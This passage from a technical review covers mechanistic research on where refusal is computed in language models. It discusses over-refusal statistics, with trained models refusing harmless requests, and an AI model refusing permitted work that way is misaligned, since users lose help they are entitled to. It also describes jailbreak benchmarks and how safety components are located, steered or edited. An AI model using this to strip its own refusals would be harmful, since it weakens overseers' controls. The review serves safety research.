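| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, four by a single refusal and two on the tie-break. They also came first on the 100-prompt set, with 13 refusals against 11 for the next-best block. This consistency suggests that the block has a small advantage, though the searches used the same two models and so aren't independent. The results don't show that refusal is concentrated there.

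The results for larger groups of layers fit the stronger claim poorly. Layers 8 to 11 are in the first half of both models, but in the RealSafe pair the second half transferred at least as many refusals as the first on every benchmark. On the 100 prompts, the second half transferred 44 refusals and the first half transferred 24. Groups of five layers from the start, middle and end of the network each transferred 8.

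The Llama pair does show a clear difference by depth. The first half of the layers transferred 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, while the second half, which has the same number of weights, transferred none on either. But the donor's later layers may depend on signals that only its own earlier layers produce. If so, they could contribute to refusal in the donor without causing any in the recipient.

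Zong and colleagues also copied layers from the 8 to 11 block separately and in combination in the RealSafe pair. Layer 8 produced the most refusals of any single layer on all three benchmarks, with 3, 5 and 6. But on SGXSTest, copying layers 8 and 10 together produced none, and copying the whole block produced only 3. Counts this small make it hard to tell how much of this pattern is real.

### When adding blocks reduces refusal

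In five of the six searches, refusals fell at some point as more blocks were added. For RealSafe on TwinPrompt, refusals rose to 24 with six blocks and fell to 19 with all seven. For Llama on SGXSTest, they fell from 8 with six blocks to 4 with seven. Zong and colleagues conclude that the blocks interact, and that copying a selection can work better than copying every MLP.

Some of these drops could be chance, because the same model can get different counts when it is tested again. The researchers tested the block orders from the three RealSafe searches on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. With all seven blocks in place, the three hybrids are the same model regardless of order, but they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the 30 prompts. Zong and colleagues attribute the range to the order, but random sampling is a more likely cause.

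The greedy search also tends to make the score fall near the end. At each step it picks the highest of several noisy scores, so it favours blocks that scored high by chance. At the last step only one block remains, so selection can't inflate the score. On the 100 prompts, the score fell from 64 to 61, which is well within what chance could produce. Scoring the best six-block hybrid again on new prompts would show whether its advantage is real.

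The evidence is much better that blocks can produce more refusals together than separately. In the Llama pair, the eight single-block transplants produced a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, while copying all eight blocks at once produced 21. On AdvBench the figures are 1 and 17.

This can happen without any special interaction between blocks. Suppose a model refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ starts at −5 and each of eight blocks adds 1 to it.

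| Blocks copied | Score $s$ | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 8 | 3 | 95% |

Every block contributes equally here, but transplanting one block at a time would restore almost no refusals. A block that restores none by itself may therefore still contribute as much as the others.

### Over-refusal comes along too

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report that RealSafe-R1-7B, a donor model, fully refused 88.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 8.4% before safety training. All of its training prompts were harmful, so the data had no examples of helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Larger versions trained on the same data refused fewer safe prompts, and the one with 32 billion weights refused 18.8%.

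Some of this caution transferred with the weights. Zong and colleagues used the same kind of filter to collect harmless prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. On TwinPrompt, the MLP hybrid refused 11 of 30 such prompts and the attention hybrid refused none. On the larger set of 100, the MLP hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2.

The MLP weights transferred 61% of the refusals of harmful requests and 33% of the over-refusals. The over-refusals also appeared later in the search. With three transplanted blocks, the TwinPrompt hybrid refused 16 harmful prompts and 2 harmless ones; with six, it refused 24 and 9. The simple score above could explain this. If harmless requests start further from refusal than harmful ones, a moderate shift toward refusal would affect mostly harmful requests, and a larger shift would affect both. A hybrid with fewer blocks would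 then be a milder version of the donor, and its blocks need not be any better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

In the Llama pair, the MLP hybrid refused none of the five harmless TwinPrompt requests that passed the filter. With so few requests, its true refusal rate could still be fairly high. On SGXSTest it refused 3 of 18.

### Activation patching in Llama 3.2 1B

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for preferences with activation patching. He compared two versions of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, the base model and Meta's Instruct version, on 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each pair he computed

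$$\Delta = \log p(y_c|x) - \log p(y_r|x)$$

which is higher when the model favours the response that people chose. He then ran the base model with one layer's activations replaced by those of the tuned model, and measured how much $\Delta$ rose.

The effect was largest in a narrow band of middle layers. Chaudhury also used LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero, to predict the effect from how much each layer's activations differed between the two models. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. At layer 9, patching four directions of the activations had about the same effect as patching all directions (161.6 against 160.3). He concludes that preference training acts through a small, mid-layer bottleneck.

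The layer number matches Zong and colleagues' result, but layer 8 is halfway through this model and only a quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 8B. The two experiments also test different things. A layer's activations include the contributions of all earlier layers, so replacing them at layer 8 brings in those contributions too. The weights responsible could be anywhere in layers 0 to 8.

The regression also provides weaker support than it appears to. Its coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, which means that pairs with bigger differences at that layer gained less from patching.

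The study provides little evidence about refusal specifically, because it scored prewritten responses, many of them about helpfulness, and never counted refusals in generated text. Manacá's DPO run showed that those two measures can differ widely. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as supervised in the text but labels it DPO in a figure, so the study isn't clear evidence about DPO either. He acknowledges that his results, which come from one model pair and part of one dataset, may not apply to other cases.

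### Earlier claims about safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) had already pointed to the middle of the network in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They compared the activations that harmful and ordinary requests produce in four chat models. The two kinds of request looked alike in the first few layers, but a gap then grew quickly over a run of middle layers before levelling off. The three pretrained versions they could check had no noticeable gap, so they credit the gap to safety training.

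They then amplified different ranges of layers to see which most affected over-refusal. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, layers 6 to 14 had the most effect, and amplifying them raised refusals of harmless but alarming requests from 169 to 297 out of 721. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective range was roughly layers 6 to 12, which includes the block that Zong and colleagues found in their searches.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same gap opening in the middle layers. By contrast, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that simple classifiers could already recognise harmful requests from the early layers. On that account, safety training acts in the middle layers by linking harmful requests to negative words and ordinary ones to positive words. The two findings may be compatible, because Li, Yao and colleagues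 averaged the similarity of whole activation vectors, which can hide a small difference that a classifier picks up.

In a small transplant experiment, Li, Yao and colleagues also copied the second half of Llama 3 8B's chat version into its base model, which then gave better answers but still refused nothing. They take this as a sign that the later layers handle meaning, after the middle layers have detected harmful intent. The Llama pair in the newer study fits that account, but the RealSafe pair doesn't, since its second half transferred at least as many refusals as its first half.

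### Safety neurons, and a test of whether they stay put

A second group of studies looks for refusal in individual neurons. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with SFT and then with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much DPO changed their activations. Then they ran the SFT models, replacing the activations of the top 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total) at every token with those from the DPO models.

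This recovered over 90% of DPO's gain in safety, as scored by a separate model that rates how harmful responses are. Random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Recovery was lower on some other prompts, such as 81% for Llama 2 on HarmBench. The top neurons also overlapped heavily with those that mattered most for helpfulness, but safety training and helpfulness training pushed the shared neurons towards different activations. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why making a model safer can make it somewhat less helpful.

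These figures look far more concentrated than those for toxicity, where 256 toxic neurons explained at most a quarter of DPO's effect, but Chen and colleagues used about 80 times as many neurons and chose them by how much they had changed. Random neurons had mostly changed less, so the control can't distinguish neurons that are important for safety from neurons that changed a lot. DPO could also adjust only a multiplier on each MLP neuron, with every original weight frozen, so the experiment could not have found a role for changed attention weights.

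The idea of a fixed set of safety neurons remains common, and Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, build a method on it. If the set is a property of the model, different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same neurons. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, put this to the test. They ran four published methods for finding safety regions on ten datasets each and measured the overlap:

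$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0\cap S_1\cap\dots\cap S_9|}{|S_0\cup S_1\cup\dots\cup S_9|}$$

Here $S_i$ is the region found with dataset $i$. The score is 1 if all ten regions are identical and 0 if no weight appears in all of them.

For methods that select individual weights, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. When the researchers removed weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.37. For a method that selects neurons, it fell from about 0.5 or 0.6 to below 0.2. For a method that works on low-rank adapters, it was 0.01 in one model. Li, Su and colleagues saw the gap in the middle layers with all ten datasets, but they could not reproduce the step that determines exactly which layers count as safety layers.

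They describe the overlap as low to moderate and doubt that current methods find a stable safety region. That may be a little harsh. One method reached an overlap of 0.29 when selecting 1% of a model's weights, which is far above chance, since ten random selections of that size would share practically no weights. The methods seem to find a common core, but its boundaries depend on the prompts. The model also uses much of this core for ordinary requests.

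Researchers disagree about whether fixing safety-related weights during later training helps preserve refusals. Li, Yao and colleagues found that fixing the safety layers helped, but Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that fixing individual safety-critical weights did not.

### Attention heads

Transplanting attention weights had modest effects, which seems to conflict with work on attention heads. Li, Su and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues in which a single head had a very large effect on how often a model gave harmful answers.

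Both results can be right, because transplanting a weight that is the same in both models has no effect, however much refusal depends on it. Safety training may have barely changed a head that matters for refusal. Checking this would require running both tests on the same pair of models.

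## One dataset, three training objectives: how refusal is computed

The models in the weight transplants differed in data, starting point and training method, so we can't tell from them what the method contributes. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tried to isolate the method's effect. They used three different methods to train each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse harmful requests. They then compared how the nine models arrive at a refusal, partly by measuring each one's refusal direction.

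### The refusal direction

To find this direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations $h(x)$ at one layer and one token position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful } x} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{harmless } x} h(x)$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be (2, 0), and only the first number would help to tell the two kinds apart.

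The formula picks up whatever differs between the two sets of requests, which may include their topics or phrasing, so a causal test is needed to show that the direction affects refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that changing a model's activations along this direction influences whether the model refuses.

A later study by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, describes refusal as a cone containing several independent directions, with the difference of averages as its axis. This makes it harder to compare models. Suppose two models rely on the same two directions, at right angles to each other, but in different proportions, so that their differences of averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is only 0.6, even though both models use the same two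 directions.

### What post-training keeps from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with fine-tuned versions to identify what fine-tuning does not change. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned versions are the SFT model from Tülu 3 and Meta's Instruct model.

Fine-tuning left factual knowledge in the same places in the model. The researchers copied activations from a true statement into a matching false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where the copy pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". The maps for the base and fine-tuned Llama models correlated at 0.979 or higher. Fine-tuning also preserved the direction that separates true statements from false ones, which the researchers again computed as a difference of averages. A classifier built from the base model's direction scored within four percentage points of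 the fine-tuned models' own classifiers.

The refusal direction changed much more. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions in both fine-tuned versions. Du and colleagues also added refusal directions to the activations while the models processed harmless requests, which should make the models refuse. The table shows the share of harmless requests refused.

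| Model | Unmodified | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base Llama model could already refuse some requests. Unmodified, it refused 21% of harmful requests, and its own refusal direction could make it refuse harmless ones. But base-model directions worked poorly in three of the four fine-tuned models.

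The Tülu model is the exception. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced the Instruct model's internal tendency to refuse, which would explain why the base direction had less effect there. Comparing these two models can't test this, because Meta did not train its Instruct version from the Tülu model.

Some of the apparent change may also come from how it was measured. The three Llama directions came from the same layer but from different token positions, and the base model had a different prompt format. The test also added each direction at its original length, so a short base direction could have a weak effect even if it pointed the right way. Still, the result holds in three model families, and Nguyen and colleagues also found that training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in all three families they tested.

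### How ORPO differs from DPO

One of the three training methods is odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed to replace separate SFT and DPO stages with a single one. They had noticed that when they used SFT to train a small model only on preferred responses, the rejected responses also became more likely, because the SFT loss does not penalise them.

ORPO adds a penalty for this. Let $P(y)$ be the average probability per token of a response $y$ (the geometric average, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage). The odds of the response are $P(y)/(1-P(y))$, and the loss is

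$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_c) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right)$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred response $y_c$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected response $y_r$. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

ORPO has no reference model, so it can start from a base model and needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference methods, lists the missing reference model and the added SFT term as ORPO's main differences from DPO.

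The SFT term also protects against likelihood displacement. This table uses invented probabilities for a refusal and a harmful answer, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

| | Start | Refusal rises | Both responses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, probability per token | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Harmful answer, probability per token | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| SFT term | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Odds-ratio term, before weighting | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
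| Total loss | 1.30 | 0.53 | 1.62 |

In the last column, the refusal has become less likely, but it is now far more likely than the harmful answer. The DPO loss would fall as a result, even though the ORPO loss rises. Much of the ORPO loss at this setting is ordinary SFT loss, so ORPO here is closer to SFT with an extra push away from harmful answers than to DPO.

### Safety and over-refusal

For SFT, Nguyen and colleagues used 16,000 harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. For SFT with reasoning, they used the same prompts but put a chain of reasoning by GPT-4o before each answer to explain why the request was safe or harmful. For ORPO, they used pairs of responses to BeaverTails prompts. All three methods updated every weight.

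The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response to harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and how often it refused harmless prompts from XSTest. The WildJailbreak prompts are written to get around refusals, and StrongREJECT mixes direct requests with disguised ones.

| Model and training | Harmful responses: StrongREJECT | Harmful responses: WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
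|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
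| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT had the highest over-refusal in every family and was never the safest. ORPO had the fewest harmful responses in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning on StrongREJECT is too small to count in Qwen. (A summary in the paper nevertheless credits reasoning with the strongest reduction.)

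Gemma with reasoning almost never over-refused, but it was much less resistant to disguised requests than ORPO, responding harmfully to 38.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts. On StrongREJECT, where it gave few harmful responses, it looks like the best compromise.

### What else differed between the runs

Nguyen and colleagues describe the comparison as holding the data fixed and varying only the objective. That is not quite what they did.

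ORPO needs pairs, so they matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts with responses in the original dataset and obtained 11,179 training examples, against 20,000 for the other methods. Three passes in batches of 128 therefore take about 260 steps for ORPO and 470 for the others. They don't mention any Alpaca requests in the ORPO data. If there were none, safety prompts made up a fifth of the data for SFT and all of it for ORPO, which could explain much of ORPO's lead on harmful requests. But training only on safety prompts would normally raise over-refusal, and ORPO refused fewer harmless requests than SFT in all three families.

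SFT and SFT with reasoning use the same loss function but train the model to imitate different text. Any difference between their results comes from training on GPT-4o's reasoning, so it isn't evidence that the objective matters independently of the data.

The two kinds of error were also measured differently. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified responses to harmful prompts as safe or harmful, while a search for phrases such as "I cannot" counted refusals of harmless prompts. The phrase search was needed because a needless refusal is safe text. Llama Guard flagged none of the responses from Gemma after SFT, where the phrase search found 36.0% refusals. However, the first two columns don't count refusals. A confused or evasive response to a harmful prompt passes as safe, so the 0.0% for Gemma after ORPO doesn't show that it declined all 420 prompts. Running one refusal classifier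 on both harmful and harmless prompts would help.

Nguyen and colleagues left out PPO and other methods that generate new responses during training, because each model would then have seen different data. They did not test DPO either. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about how refusals from RLHF or DPO work, and ORPO is an imperfect substitute because most of its loss is SFT.

### Directions and layers

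In all three model families, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, all three directions converged in layers 13 to 21, and the SFT and ORPO directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.72 near the end of the network. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. The directions converged least in Llama.

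The direction's length relative to the size of the activations followed a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues report that in Llama and Qwen models trained with SFT or ORPO, it peaked about two thirds to five sixths of the way through the network, while in those trained with reasoning it rose gradually. In Gemma, the ORPO direction kept growing into the late layers.

They conclude that reasoning creates a different kind of refusal computation. A simpler possibility is that it changes when the model computes refusal. After this training, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before every answer, so they did not need to compute refusal by the end of the prompt. If the activations were recorded there, as is usual, the refusal direction would be weaker and different. Llama provides some evidence against this, since it often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning and its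 direction still differed. Measuring the direction again just after the reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for chance. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the directions are fairly stable when they resample the prompts, but they don't report repeating the training with a different seed, so we don't know how similar the directions from two SFT runs would be.

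To find which layers matter for refusal, they replaced a harmful prompt's activations with a harmless prompt's at one layer and measured how far the model moved from refusing towards complying. The effect was largest in late layers for all nine models. As in Chaudhury's experiment, though, the replaced activations also include the effects of all earlier layers, so late layers would show large effects for almost any behaviour.

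### The balance of MLPs and attention

Nguyen and colleagues then patched individual MLPs and attention heads in only the five layers with the largest effects. A positive score means a component supports refusal, and a negative score means it works against refusal.

| | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Several MLPs |
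| Gemma | Similar effects across components | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Similar effects across components |
| Qwen | MLPs | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, refusal depended more on MLPs and less on attention when training included reasoning or preference pairs. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs under all three training objectives, so the objective does not cause this shift in every model. In Gemma, refusal was spread across components after SFT and ORPO, with scores between +0.24 and +0.47, while training with reasoning produced an uneven pattern.

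The size difference favours the MLPs even more here than in the weight transplants, because a single attention head in Llama has less than 1% as many weights as an MLP block. Patching all of a layer's attention heads together would be a fairer test. The search also covered only late layers, so it could not have found a role for layers 8 to 11, where transplanted MLP weights had a slight advantage.

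The details are also somewhat unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the component rankings for Gemma trained with SFT and ORPO changed considerably (average rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39), as expected if many components have similar effects. Rankings for models trained with reasoning were steadier, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 across the three families. Between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model under matched conditions, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

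### The claimed three-way trade-off

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues argue that none of their methods achieves three goals at once: making refusal independent of any small set of components, making a model safer without reducing its general ability, and letting developers correct its safety behaviour with small, targeted edits.

They tested the second and third goals by steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations while the model runs. The results varied widely between models. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering five layers towards refusal lowered harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2% and barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. In Qwen after SFT, harmful responses fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but the knowledge score fell from 59% to 30%. In Llama after SFT, moderate steering reduced the knowledge score from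 35.5% to zero, although 35.5% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Steering a single attention head had little effect in Gemma and made Llama's output incoherent.

The evidence that each model has some fault is stronger than the evidence that the three goals trade off against each other. Nguyen and colleagues treat ORPO's over-refusal as a failure to separate safety from ability. But they define separation as steering without loss of ability, and Gemma meets that definition after ORPO, since its knowledge scores stay between 44% and 47% throughout. They also fault the reasoning method for the extra computation needed to generate reasoning, although efficiency is not one of the three goals.

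Two of the goals, robustness to small changes and ease of correction, conflict almost by definition. If many components contribute equally to refusal, changing one of them can't have much effect. This trade-off seems real, but it need not involve general ability. Nguyen and colleagues limit their claim to the methods and models they tested, and results from nine models can't show that other methods would face the same limits.

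### Small MLP changes that act on harmful requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared how SFT, DPO and unlearning change a model's weights. Unlearning trains a model on the safe response while making the harmful one less likely. Most of their evidence comes from a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each input combines a task with something to perform it on, because neither is harmful alone. Designing a cycle is harmless, for example, but designing a bomb is not. A special token represents a refusal.

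All three methods changed the MLP weights only slightly. If $\Delta W$ is the change to a matrix $W$, the new output is

$$(W+\Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

and the last term is the whole effect of safety training on that matrix for a given input. Jain and colleagues found that $\Delta W x$ was much larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones, for which it was close to zero. Its output also pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix could barely produce.

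For example, training might add the rank-one update $\Delta W = 0.5\,uv^{\top}$ to a weight matrix, where $v = (0, 1)$ detects harmful inputs and $u$ is a new output direction. A harmless input of $(1, 0)$ gives $v\cdot x = 0$, so the output stays the same. A harmful input of $(0.6, 0.8)$ adds $0.4u$ to the output, which later layers can turn into a refusal. The update therefore changes behaviour only on harmful inputs, even though the same weights process every input.

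In Jain and colleagues' experiments, safety training separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, which may be how a refusal direction arises. A single direction came to account for about 62% of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% within the safe one. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than SFT did, but all three methods made the same kind of change, which is consistent with the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions in Nguyen and colleagues' models. When Jain and colleagues made the SFT change larger than training had made it, refusals became more robust and performance on safe inputs was maintained.

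Similar clusters appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but those comparisons were between Meta's chat models and their pretrained versions, which differ in much more than safety training. The main weight analysis covered the first MLP matrix in each of the last two layers and left out attention. It shows that small MLP changes can act selectively on harmful requests, but not how much of refusal depends on them.

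## Localized edits and low-rank adapters compared with full training

The selective MLP changes that Jain and colleagues found were a by-product of ordinary training. Developers can also make a small change deliberately, either by training a low-rank adapter or by calculating an edit and applying it to chosen weights. Four measures matter when comparing either method with full training: refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, general ability, and the number of weights changed.

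### Adapters and full training on the same safety data

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* makes the most direct comparison. The researchers trained four chat models with SFT and with DPO, training either all the weights or only an adapter. Every run used about 4,000 harmful prompts from the SafeEdit dataset, written in 15 styles meant to get past refusals. SFT used a safe response to each prompt, and DPO paired that response with an unsafe one. Some full-parameter runs also included 12,000 general examples, but none of the adapter runs did.

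The table gives percentages for two of the models. "Unsafe" is the share of responses to disguised harmful prompts (WildJailbreak) that a classifier judged unsafe. "Knowledge" is the score on a multiple-choice test (MMLU), and "maths" is the score on a set of competition problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: unsafe | Knowledge | Maths | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
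| None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| SFT, all weights | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| SFT, all weights, with general data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| SFT, adapter | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| DPO, all weights | 16.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 6.5 | 11.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, all weights, with general data | 30.0 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 21.2 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| DPO, adapter | 29.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 54.4 | 46.2 |

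With SFT, the adapter gave the better compromise. It removed nearly all of Llama's unsafe responses and lowered its score by at most one point on either test. Training all the weights made Llama slightly safer but lowered its maths score by 13 points. In Mistral 7B, however, the adapter lowered the knowledge score from 56.8% to 53.4%.

With DPO, the adapter did much less for safety. In Qwen, it removed about a quarter of the unsafe responses, while full training removed 60% but lowered the maths score by five points. An adapter therefore seems to limit how much training changes the model, which helps when training would otherwise go too far but hurts in other cases.

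Llama gave more unsafe responses after DPO with general data added than before any safety training. The added pairs came from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's comparisons, so this may be another case of ordinary preference data weakening refusals.

Much of the drop in Llama's knowledge scores, to 9.3% and 11.8%, may be over-refusal, and it probably isn't a severe loss of ability. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed every time would still score about 25%. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the response began with the right option, so a refusal scored zero. Llama's maths score was unchanged after full-parameter DPO, and the researchers noticed when reading the outputs that models trained only on safety data often refused harmless requests. The study did not measure over-refusal separately for any of the models.

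The comparison also depends on when training stopped. Full-parameter SFT ran for three passes through the data and had driven unsafe responses almost to zero by the end. A version saved earlier might have matched the adapter on both safety and ability. The adapters also used a learning rate ten times higher, because the researchers found that adapters learned slowly at a low rate and full training destroyed other abilities at a high one.

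### The claim of a separate safety subspace

The paper explains the adapter's low cost by arguing that safety occupies a nearly separate subspace. The argument uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$W = USV^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and $S$ lists how strongly the matrix responds to each input direction. If the update $\Delta W$ responds only to input directions that the original matrix $W_0$ does not respond to, the update should not interfere with the original matrix.

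The rank-one example in the previous section left harmless inputs unchanged for much the same reason.

To test this, the researchers took the eight strongest input directions of each original matrix and of its update, and computed the cosine similarity between each original direction and each update direction. The largest similarities were usually below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full training.

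This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A matrix with 4,096 input directions normally responds to nearly all of them, so an update can avoid the strongest eight and still overlap heavily with the other 4,088. Random directions would also pass the test. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and with 64 comparisons in each of Llama's 224 attention and MLP matrices, the largest similarity would be about 0.06 by chance.

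The way adapters are initialized may explain the result. Developers usually fill $A$ with random numbers, and the input directions of an adapter's update $BA$ all lie in the row space of $A$. If training changes $A$ only a little, those directions will stay close to random, whatever the adapter learns.

Two other results support the claim better. Adapters trained on code and on finance overlapped more with the original matrices than the safety adapter did, and harmed other abilities more. Compared with full-parameter SFT, the SFT adapter also moved the activations at the last token of a prompt less for harmless prompts and more for harmful ones, even though its weight update was larger in most layers. Jain and colleagues found the same selectivity in their small MLP changes. The activation result shows that the adapter acts mainly on harmful prompts, but it doesn't show that safety has its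 own subspace.

### Few numbers, many weights

An adapter with few trainable numbers can still alter every weight in a matrix. The extreme case is a rank-one edit, which adds $\lambda u k^{\top}$ to a matrix, where $u$ is an output direction, $k$ an input direction and $\lambda$ the strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the MLP matrices measures 4,096 by 14,336:

$$4{,}096 + 14{,}336 = 18{,}432 \qquad\qquad 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336 = 58{,}720{,}256$$

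About 18,000 numbers determine the edit, but it can change 58.7 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. The table shows the same calculation for larger and smaller changes. The next sections explain the edits in the last two rows.

| Change | Numbers that determine it | Weights it can alter | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit to one MLP matrix, Llama 3.1 8B | 18,432 | 58.7 million | 0.7% |
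| Rank-8 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, Llama 3.1 8B | 21 million | 7.0 billion | 87% |
| Edit to one attention head, Llama 2 7B | 4,224 | 0.5 million | 0.008% |
| Edit to two matrices in one layer, Llama 2 7B | 19,200 | 61.9 million | 0.9% |

Full-parameter DPO changed about 1.9 billion of the weights in Tülu 3 8B. A low-rank adapter can change more than that once a developer adds the product of its two matrices to the original weights.

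Because of rounding, the edit may change fewer weights than the maximum in the table. If a rank-one edit of strength 1 is spread evenly over the 58.7 million weights, it moves each by about 0.00013, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring bf16 values near 0.02. At a strength of 0.1, most weights near 0.02 would round back to their old values.

### From a steering vector to weight edits

Direct edits come from research on changing single facts in a model. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual approach as locating the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, then updating only those weights. Ideally, this changes the model's responses to the targeted requests and no others. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to harmful responses in 2024 with DINM, which locates and edits one layer. The SafeEdit prompts in the adapter study come from the same work.

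*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) spreads its edits over many components. It starts from a steering vector, like the refusal directions that Nguyen and colleagues added to activations. For each attention block and each MLP block, it averages the block's outputs separately over refusals of harmful prompts and over helpful responses to harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the vector $v$ for that block, and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

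They edit single attention heads and single MLP neurons. If $W$ is a component's output matrix, the edit is again $\Delta W = \lambda u k^{\top}$, where $\lambda$, $u$ and $k$ each come from a separate requirement.

1. The output direction $u$ is $\hat v$, because the edit should move the component's output towards refusal and in no other direction.
2. The input direction $k$ is $W^{\top}\hat v$, scaled to length 1. This choice makes the edit strongest on the inputs for which the component already contributes most, for or against refusal.
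3. The strength $\lambda$ depends on an importance score $g$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's output for its average input. The score is positive for components that usually support refusal and negative for those that usually oppose it.

The formula for the strength is

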